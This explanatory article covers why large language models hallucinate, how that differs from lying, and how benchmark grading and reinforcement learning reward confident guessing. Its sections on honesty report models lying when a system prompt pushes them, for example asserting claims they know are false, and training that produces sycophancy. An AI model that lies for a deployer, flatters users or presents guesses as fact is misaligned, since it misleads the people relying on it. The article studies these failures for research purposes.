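# Hallucination in large language models: causes, measurement, and whether it helps or hinders deceptive writing

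## What is a hallucination, and how does it differ from a lie?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer most everyday questions well, but they sometimes state an invented fact in the same confident tone as a true one. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an announcement from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives an example. OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the group, and it gave three different titles, all wrong.

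*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the announcement, has a slightly different version of the example, in which three chatbots answer once each. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a title and a year for Kalai's dissertation (2002, 2005 and 2007; the correct year is 2001). DeepSeek placed the degree at Harvard and Llama at MIT. None of these answers looks odd. "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" is a plausible dissertation title, and a reader who had never heard of Kalai would have no reason to doubt it.

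### How a model produces text

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model may receive the name DEEPSEEK, for instance, as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses all the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token based on those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

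A model usually picks each token partly by chance. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) explains that a setting called temperature controls how much. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a higher one it picks less probable tokens more often. This is how one chatbot can give three titles for one dissertation. If no title is clearly the most probable, each run can produce a different one. No step in this process checks a library catalogue. Developers can attach a search tool to a model, but none of the three chatbots in the paper's test searched the web.

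The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. No labels mark which statements in the text are true or false. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, and graded tasks. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a scoring system gives it a reward, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An answer can earn a high reward without being true. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that reinforcement learning from human feedback produces sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user.

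Abstention means declining to answer, or answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues tried to get the model DeepSeek-V3 to abstain by asking for Kalai's birthday and requesting an answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. With no information about someone's birthday, it could give each of the 365 dates the same probability. If it then answered with a date picked at random, it would be wrong 364 times in 365, and the reader would not see how uncertain the model was.

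### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact without anyone having asked it to invent. OpenAI's shorter definition is "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The definition here adds statements that are unsupported but not false, and it excludes requested fiction, such as an imaginary town that a chatbot invents for a novelist (Kalai and colleagues also make an exception for fiction).

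Researchers do not agree on a definition of hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said their own work had done so. Hallucination rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable, because one study may count "I'm not sure, but maybe 2003" as a hallucination while another does not.

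The dissertation titles are errors about the world. A different kind of error occurs when a user asks a model to summarize, translate or answer a question from a document, and the output doesn't match that document. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, illustrate this with a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumps over a creek. A translation that says a girl jumps contradicts the original, while one that calls the creek large adds a detail that isn't in the original but might be true.

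An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the document states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is factually correct but unfaithful to the document, which is a fault if the user wants to know what the document contains, but not if they want to know Google's age. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) therefore treats factuality and hallucination as separate concepts. Factuality must be checked against an outside authority, while hallucination concerns only whether a response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use.

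Many papers label hallucinations "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but the labels are less helpful than they look because their definitions vary. Berberette and colleagues call a hallucination extrinsic if the source text can neither confirm nor refute it. Kalai and colleagues call it extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. The invented dissertation titles fit the second definition, but they fit the first only trivially, since there was no source text.

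### Confabulation and bullshit

Many critics object to the word "hallucination" because in people it means a perception without a stimulus, and a language model that names the wrong year is not perceiving anything. Berberette and colleagues prefer "confabulation", the clinical word for filling gaps with false memories, without intending to deceive. That seems closer to what happened with the dissertation.

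"Confabulation" also has several technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for hallucinations that are arbitrary as well as wrong. Kim and colleagues use it for wrong answers that persist, with no expression of doubt, when the question is reworded and the instructions and sampling settings are changed without adding hints. In such cases the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. If any of these variations produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.

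The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this indifference in language models. It compares the probability a model assigns to a statement being true with what the model claims about the statement in conversation (1 for true, 0 for false). The paper's Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two over many statements. If the claims follow the model's own estimates, r is near +1 and the index is near 0. The index is also near 0 if the claims systematically reverse the estimates, because r is then near −1. This reversal is lying, which depends on the truth as closely as honesty does. An index near 1 means that the claims are almost uncorrelated with the estimates.

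On this measure, some hallucinations are honest mistakes, in which the model's estimate is wrong and its claim follows the estimate. In others, the claim does not depend on the estimate at all. "Confabulation" suits the first kind and "bullshit" the second, so neither word describes all hallucinations.

### One false sentence, three origins

Take the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia". (The capital is Canberra.) A model might produce it in three quite different situations.

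1. A user asks for the capital, and the model answers Sydney because that is the answer its training has made most probable. This is a hallucination.
2. A tour company has set the model up to sell trips to Sydney. A customer asks whether the trip includes the capital, and the model replies that Sydney is the capital, although it answers Canberra whenever someone asks in a neutral setting. Nobody requested a false statement. This is a lie, in the sense that researchers give the word.
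3. A teacher who is preparing a true-or-false quiz asks for a false sentence about Australia's capital, and the model supplies one. This is a requested falsehood.

The words are identical in both cases, so the text alone cannot show which case it is. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. People may object to the idea that a program has beliefs, so the paper uses a practical definition, in which a model's belief is whatever it answers consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. The researchers ask a neutral question three times, ask again in a setting that gives the model a reason to say something false, and compare the answers. The answers would differ in the tour company case but not in the case of the plain error. Separate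 tests are needed to find out whether a model can recognise its own fabrications afterwards.

The first two cases are harder to tell apart than the definition suggests. A semantic illusion also contradicts an answer the model gives when the question is worded differently, yet no one would call the Moses mistake a lie. The difference is the incentive, since in the tour case the model states the falsehood only when it serves a goal.

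The second and third cases also tend to merge in practice. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) measures hallucination as the probability that a model does not give a true answer to a plain question, and lying as the same probability when the model has an intent to lie. That intent may come from a sales role or a direct instruction to lie, so the paper's "lying" includes requested falsehoods. MASK also mixes the two cases. Some of its scenarios have the model mislead the user directly, while in others it is asked to write text, such as a press statement, that could mislead someone else.

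The third case is the central one for studying deception by people. The sentence in the teacher's quiz deceives nobody, but it becomes disinformation when a person passes it off as true in order to mislead, and the intent is that person's. The person could also mislead without any falsehoods by paltering, which means choosing or arranging true statements to give a false impression.

### Why an accurate model may still write falsehoods

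A model that rarely hallucinates is not necessarily honest, though Ren and colleagues complain that developers have encouraged people to assume so by presenting tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. A hallucination test shows how a model answers neutral questions, but not what it does when a user or a company wants a false answer. Whether the model refuses in that case depends mostly on how its developers trained it to treat such requests.

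MASK shows that models can be more accurate without being more honest. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Among ten prominent models, the share of examples on which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the individual scores are out of date.

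The pattern has not gone away, though. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model misrepresents files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than its predecessors did, but that it was less honest on MASK than the other recent Claude models. It was more willing to write that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids when the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) steered it that way. Its written reasoning identified the claims as false, so more knowledge would not have changed these answers. It went along partly because it classed the requests as "low-harm". On factual questions, the model abstained less than Claude Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

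An experiment by Huan and colleagues on a model's internal components supports the same conclusion. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions it got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. When they switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, its rate of lying fell to about its ordinary error rate. So, at least in this small model and on short factual questions, lying on request relied on a few components that the model could lose without becoming much less accurate.

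If anything, accuracy should make a model better at writing falsehoods on request. To name a wrong capital every time, a model has to be able to identify the right one and avoid it. A model could also get many facts wrong and still refuse every request for disinformation.

### Does invention help a deceiver?

There are two opposed hypotheses about what hallucination does for someone who uses a model to deceive.

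According to the first view, fabricated details such as names, figures, quotations and sources make a false story more convincing, and a model that produces them fluently saves the deceiver the work of inventing them. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone may make hallucinations credible to readers, but calls this speculative and in need of empirical testing.

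The second hypothesis is that hallucination makes deceptive text unreliable and easy to expose. A deceiver usually wants to repeat one particular falsehood and surround it with details that survive a check. A model that gives three different titles for one dissertation is poorly suited to this. Anyone who looks up an invented source can discover that it doesn't exist, and an unplanned error in a minor detail can discredit the parts of the story that the deceiver prepared carefully.

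A deceiver who wants fabricated details can simply ask for them, and a model that never hallucinated might still supply them, which complicates both hypotheses. The tendency to hallucinate therefore matters only if it makes a requested falsehood more or less effective, and an experiment that compares false text with true text will not isolate that effect. The hypotheses could also each hold in different conditions. An anonymous message that people read once and forget can succeed despite a wrong date, but a campaign that journalists follow for months probably cannot. Much depends on how far specific detail persuades readers and how often anyone checks it.

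## Why does learning from text lead a model to invent facts?

Models copy some of their false statements from their training data. Web text contains conspiracy theories, outdated figures and plain mistakes, and a model that learns to predict this text also learns to repeat them. Post-training removes some of these errors, especially common misconceptions. But copying can't explain all of a model's false statements. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, and it is unlikely that all three appeared in its training data.

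In the OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof covers any method that fits a probability distribution to a body of text, whatever the model's architecture. It does not rely on models producing one word at a time, as human speakers also do. Many people blame hallucination on this process because a model can begin a sentence that has no true ending.

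### From judging statements to producing them

The proof compares producing true statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues call the second task "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which is assumed to contain only true statements. The other half are picked at random from all plausible false statements. A judge who guesses blindly gets half of the test wrong on average.

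Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let E be the number of plausible false statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it.

If the judge accepts a false statement, the model produces that statement with a probability above 1/E. The same statement comes up in the test with a probability of only 1/(2E), because false statements make up half of the test and are all equally likely. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

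Now suppose the judge rejects some true statements, and these make up 30% of the training text. A calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. If there are V true statements, those below the threshold hold at most V/E in total, because each has a probability of at most 1/E. This total is small, so nearly all of the 30% must go to false statements. That is again about twice the rejected truths' share of the test, which was 15%.

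Together, the two cases give the theorem:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the judge gets wrong. V/E is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

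A birthday shows how tight the bound can be. A model with no information about someone's birthday again gives each date a probability of 1/365, assuming for now that it cannot answer "I don't know". There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. This is slightly higher than 1/365, so the judge rejects every date. It correctly rejects the false dates but also rejects the true one, which makes its misjudgement rate 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

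### Adding "I don't know" to the training text

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, argues that showing a model more examples of people admitting ignorance would not be enough to solve the problem. The theorem still holds when "I don't know" counts as a valid response.

Suppose that 60% of the answers in the training text to a question about this person's birthday are "I don't know" and 40% give the date. A calibrated model that has not seen the date will abstain 60% of the time and name a random date 40% of the time, so just under 40% of its responses will be false. It has learned how often people abstain, but not that it should abstain when it lacks the fact.

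A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model is badly calibrated. Abstentions make up 100% of its output but only 60% of the training text, so δ is 40 percentage points and the lower bound drops to zero. A model can therefore avoid the errors by departing from the statistics of that text.

Pretraining tends to reduce any such departure because it adjusts the model to minimize a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If a model gives 70% of its probability to statements above the threshold when they make up only 60% of the text, shifting a little probability to the other statements will reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss under this adjustment. The slope is zero at the minimum, so a model that can be adjusted in this simple way should finish pretraining with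 a small δ.

This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold, and even a model that knows nothing can satisfy it. There is some evidence that real models are calibrated after pretraining. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that the theory needs a slightly different kind of calibration, which concerns the statements a model generates freely.

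### Facts that appear only once

The theorem links errors to misjudgements, so it matters which statements are hard to judge. Spelling is easy because it follows patterns. Country capitals follow no pattern, but they appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. Birthdays are harder because knowing a thousand of them does not help a model work out another, and many people's birthdays appear in a single obituary or nowhere.

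Kalai and colleagues call facts of this kind arbitrary. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. If the training text never answers a question, no judge can do better than chance on it. The language model's error rate then depends on how often it faces such questions.

The chance that the next statement will be about someone new can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose there are ten birthday statements, of which five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two are about people who appear once each. If one statement is removed at random, the chance that the other nine don't mention its subject is 2 in 10, because this happens only when the removed statement is one of the two single mentions. The share of statements whose subject appears exactly once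 is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

Their second theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of wrong answers per question (the smallest such number, if it varies), N is the number of training examples, and the term containing N accounts for chance in which facts the training text includes. Suppose a model trains on 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates, 2/E is about 0.5 percentage points, and the chance term is about 1.5 points. If δ is zero, at least 18% of the model's responses will be false. The paper rounds this to "at least 20%", which is reasonable for very large N. With only a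 million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum would fall to about 8%.

The paper also describes a calibrated learning procedure whose error rate in this example would be at most about 20.1%. The procedure memorizes every birthday in the training text, including those that appear once, and guesses only about people it has never seen. So the theorem does not imply that a model must be wrong about facts it has seen once. Those facts matter because their number indicates how many others are missing from the training text.

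The error rate is also an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, where famous people dominate. Users who ask mostly about obscure people should expect a higher rate.

Kalai and Vempala first bounded hallucination by the share of facts that appear once. Their earlier theorem has the same main terms, but it covers only text generated without a question and does not account for answers such as "I don't know". Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post about what somebody ate for lunch, where, and why. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunch posts it generates.

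Models are notorious for inventing academic references, but Kalai and Vempala note that the theorem does not explain these errors, because most real references appear many times, in other papers, in indexes and on their authors' web pages. There must be another cause, and they suggest that models may have too little capacity to store all the references.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the link between singletons and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of statements that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the hallucination rate could stay well below the singleton share. The strength of the relationship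 varied widely between models, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-Small, a small model, on invented biographies, about 28% of which appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced the hallucination rate by roughly 40%. The model's recall of facts when prompted stayed about level, but it would have kept improving without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Miao and Kearns warn that repetition may simply make a model more inclined to state the repeated facts. All of these models are tiny by current standards.

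If the theory is right, hallucinations should occur mostly in details that are both specific and obscure, such as the birthday of a minor official. In a false story written to deceive, the unplanned errors would tend to fall in those details rather than in the famous names and places. Fewer readers can spot such errors from memory, though a determined fact-checker can still find them.

### Facts that do not fit

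Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study the capacity problem. They assume a closed world, in which the training text contains every true fact and anything else counts as false, so the model never has to guess about a fact it has not seen. With enough memory it could avoid all errors, but its memory is limited.

A similar problem occurs in Bloom filters, which are compact records of which items belong to a set. A small one might be a row of 16 switches, all off at the start. To store a fact, the filter uses a fixed scrambling rule to convert it into two positions in the row, then turns on the switches there. Storing three facts might turn on switches 2 and 9, 5 and 12, and 9 and 14, leaving five of the 16 on. To check a statement, the filter applies the same rule and accepts the statement if both of its switches are on.

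This filter never rejects a fact it has stored, but it accepts some false statements. For example, it accepts a false statement that leads to switches 5 and 14, because two different facts turned those switches on. With five of the 16 switches on, the filter accepts about (5/16)², or 10%, of false statements and cannot distinguish them from the real facts.

More memory reduces the problem but does not remove it. If a filter must accept every stored fact, and facts are rare among all possible statements, it needs at least log₂(1/q) bits per fact, where q is the share of false statements that it accepts. Each extra bit per fact halves q, so three bits give a q of 1/8 and ten bits give 1/1,024.

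Even a small q can mean accepting many false statements. For example, a list of 10,000 valid identity numbers, each 13 digits long, is drawn from ten trillion possible numbers. A filter that stored the list with ten bits per number would accept nearly ten billion false numbers along with the valid ones. Storing the list exactly would take about 31 bits per number.

Guo and Li prove that a language model short of memory uses it most efficiently by being confident in some false statements, even though it can express degrees of confidence. They score the model's confidence with logarithmic loss, the kind normally used in training. The best possible model gives all the facts the same high confidence and most false statements zero confidence, but it gives a share q of the false statements exactly the same confidence as the facts. The minimum memory is again log₂(1/q) bits per fact.

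This happens because facts are rare. Rejecting every statement by default takes no memory, so memory is needed only to mark the facts as exceptions. Three bits can identify which of eight compartments a fact is in, but that compartment also contains an eighth of all false statements. Separating the fact from those false statements would take more bits.

Suppose, for example, that a chatbot has ten bits of memory for each birthday in its training text. For a person it has never read about, each of the 365 possible dates has a 1 in 1,024 chance of looking just like a stored fact. If these chances are independent, there is about a 30% chance that at least one date will. The model would then have a birthday for that person and no internal sign that anything was wrong.

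Guo and Li tested the theory on very small models, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models learned to tell 15,145 random strings of letters from other random strings. As predicted, they gave some false strings the same high confidence as the real ones. They came within about 12% of the theoretical limit on a statistical measure of how well they separated the two groups. When the researchers increased the penalty for missing a real string, the models recognised more of the real strings but also accepted many more false ones.

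For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model with two billion parameters. In some runs it learned 10,000 random identity numbers, and in others 10,000 real ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had genuine opening digits and correct check digits. All 12 runs came within 14–22% of the limit. Prior knowledge of language and books sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

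The models in these experiments judged short strings rather than writing answers, and the fine-tuning adjusted only about a ten-thousandth of Qwen's parameters. The experiments show that neural networks can behave much like Bloom filters when memory is limited, but they don't establish whether memory is limited in a chatbot with hundreds of billions of parameters. Guo and Li argue that it often is for obscure facts, because grammar, reasoning and other regularities reduce the training loss more and so take up the capacity first.

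They cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models on 400,000 synthetic profiles of people. For people who appeared four times in training, the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, reached only about 40% accuracy, and a much smaller one invented almost everything. These people were not singletons, so missing data cannot explain the errors. The errors look like the same problem as the invented references.

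### A truth chosen to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a more sweeping claim, using an argument that Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a table with every possible language model down the side and every possible question along the top. A corner of it might look like this:

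| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers on the diagonal, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2, model C on question 3, and so on for every model. The full argument gives each model a separate row for every stage of its training, so more training does not prevent this. A slightly different last row makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

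The argument is valid, but it has little to do with Kalai's birthday. It sets the correct answers after the models have given theirs, so it shows that no model can be right in every imaginable world, but leaves open whether some model could be right about ours. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they point to tasks that are too large for any existing model, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, of which there are more than a trillion for n = 40. A model will fail at this, and so will a person, but most people would not call the failure a hallucination. Xu and colleagues do, because they count any departure from the correct output as one.

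The argument also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong. A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error, if users seldom ask those questions. If they ask the first one once in two million queries, the second once in four million, the third once in eight million, and so on, the errors add up to one query in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this kind of reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

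### Which assumptions carry the conclusions

"Inevitable" means something different in each of these three results, and none of them shows that a chatbot must invent facts when people use it. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that matches the statistics of its training text must make errors at a certain minimum rate. Guo and Li show that a model with limited memory must either accept some false statements or reject some true ones. Xu and colleagues show that every model fails somewhere in some possible world.

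Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their program answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates. It is not calibrated to any large body of text, so their theorem does not apply to it. The diagonal argument works against it only if the chosen truth makes one of its answers wrong (3 + 8 is not 11, say) or if "I don't know" counts as an error. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Kalai and Vempala likewise warn that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title.

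A model can therefore avoid inventing facts by abstaining, and post-training could teach it to do so, though the usual ways of grading models reward guessing instead. But the program in the example is of little use as a general assistant, and a model that abstains more will also withhold some correct answers. Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no judgements quantifies this tradeoff. With three bits of memory per fact, a model that recognises every fact must accept at least 12.5% of false statements. If it may reject half of the facts, it can reduce that to about 0.4%. To reach zero, it must reject everything or, if the universe of statements is unlimited, have unlimited memory.

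To abstain at the right moments, a model also needs some sign that it lacks the fact, and the two theories differ on whether it would have one. If the fact was missing from the training text, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many answers. Asking several times would then produce different answers, as happened with the birthday, and the disagreement is a warning. If instead a false statement is in the same compartment as a true one, the model would give it with full confidence, perhaps every time. Requiring more confidence before the model answers would not help, because the true facts have the same score. Both kinds of error probably occur, and nobody has shown how common each is in current chatbots.

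Both statistical theories cover only arbitrary facts, so neither explains errors about things that follow a rule, such as arithmetic. The singleton theorem also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear repeatedly in the training text. When a model makes either kind of error, the cause must be something else, such as limited capacity, a question unlike anything in the training text, or a model poorly suited to the task.

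Retrieval, in which the model looks things up in a database or on the web before it answers, weakens all the results. A model that can consult an outside record does not need to hold every fact in memory, so Guo and Li's limit no longer applies. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not cover a model that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples. Kalai and Vempala recommend checking a database of facts even if it contains nothing beyond the training text, because it would still hold facts the model failed to store.

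Retrieval has limits too. The search may find nothing, and the model must then still either guess or abstain. Some errors also don't come from missing information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Counting letters is hard for a model that receives text as tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

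## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Post-training could teach a model to say it does not know when it lacks a fact, but DeepSeek-V3 still guessed at Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing to the way developers grade their models.

### What a guess is worth

Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

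OpenAI has published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher.

GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini because it abstained more often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

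Benchmarks influence models indirectly, by affecting which changes developers keep. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this simple fix cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change.

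### Charging for wrong answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions include a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

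p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, or p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when p is greater than t.

With a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 OpenAI preprint mistakenly gives 2.) If the model is 90% likely to be right, answering earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. At 60%, answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. Ordinary grading doesn't penalize wrong answers, so answering would raise the model's average score in both cases.

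The best confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model that guesses often will score higher under some penalties, and one that abstains often will score higher under others. Stating the penalty lets one model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

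Current models still guess too often when told that wrong answers lose points. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that each wrong answer would lose 3 or 9 points. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher, but all four still scored below zero, lower than if they had always replied "I don't know". The researchers also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question.

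### When the grade becomes the reward

Right-or-wrong grading has a more direct effect when developers use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. A wrong answer and "I don't know" get the same score, so training doesn't favor "I don't know" over the wrong answer. If the group also contains a lucky guess, that guess becomes more likely and "I don't know" becomes less likely.

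In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on competition mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, then gave them unanswerable questions, such as problems with a key number missing. In some cases, training cut the refusal rate by more than 80%. Afterwards, no model refused more than 16% of the questions in any of the three test sets, and most refused almost none.

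The same kind of reward damages calibration. Suppose that, given a model's training text, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. Pretraining pushes the model to assign those probabilities. If it then answers in those proportions, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time, so reinforcement learning pushes it towards always answering A. The model becomes more accurate, but it looks certain, and asking it the question again no longer reveals that B might be right.

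Experiments on small models show this pattern. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), right-or-wrong training on mathematics made Qwen3-8B more accurate but also raised a measure of its overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods for Qwen3-4B on seven tasks. Training on example answers kept the model's confidence close to its accuracy, while reinforcement learning made it overconfident. A further round of training on examples restored calibration and kept the gains from reinforcement learning.

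### What raters prefer

Many requests have no answer key. For these, developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a reward model to predict the preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. Raters can't easily check every fact in a long reply, so they may prefer a confident answer that contains a mistake to a cautious one. According to research cited in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), reward models often score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct, which trains the language model to be overconfident.

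Raters also like answers that agree with them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that preference training can make models adjust their confidence to fit the user's beliefs. A model may then confidently agree with a user who is confident but wrong.

A preference for complete answers also encourages guessing, and it can be written into a grading rubric. WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks that gives any credit for abstaining, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

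### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, largely with rewards based on whether the answer is right. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for two such models, o3 and o4-mini, reported hallucination rates of 33% and 48% on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older reasoning model o1. OpenAI said o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct claims as well as more incorrect ones.

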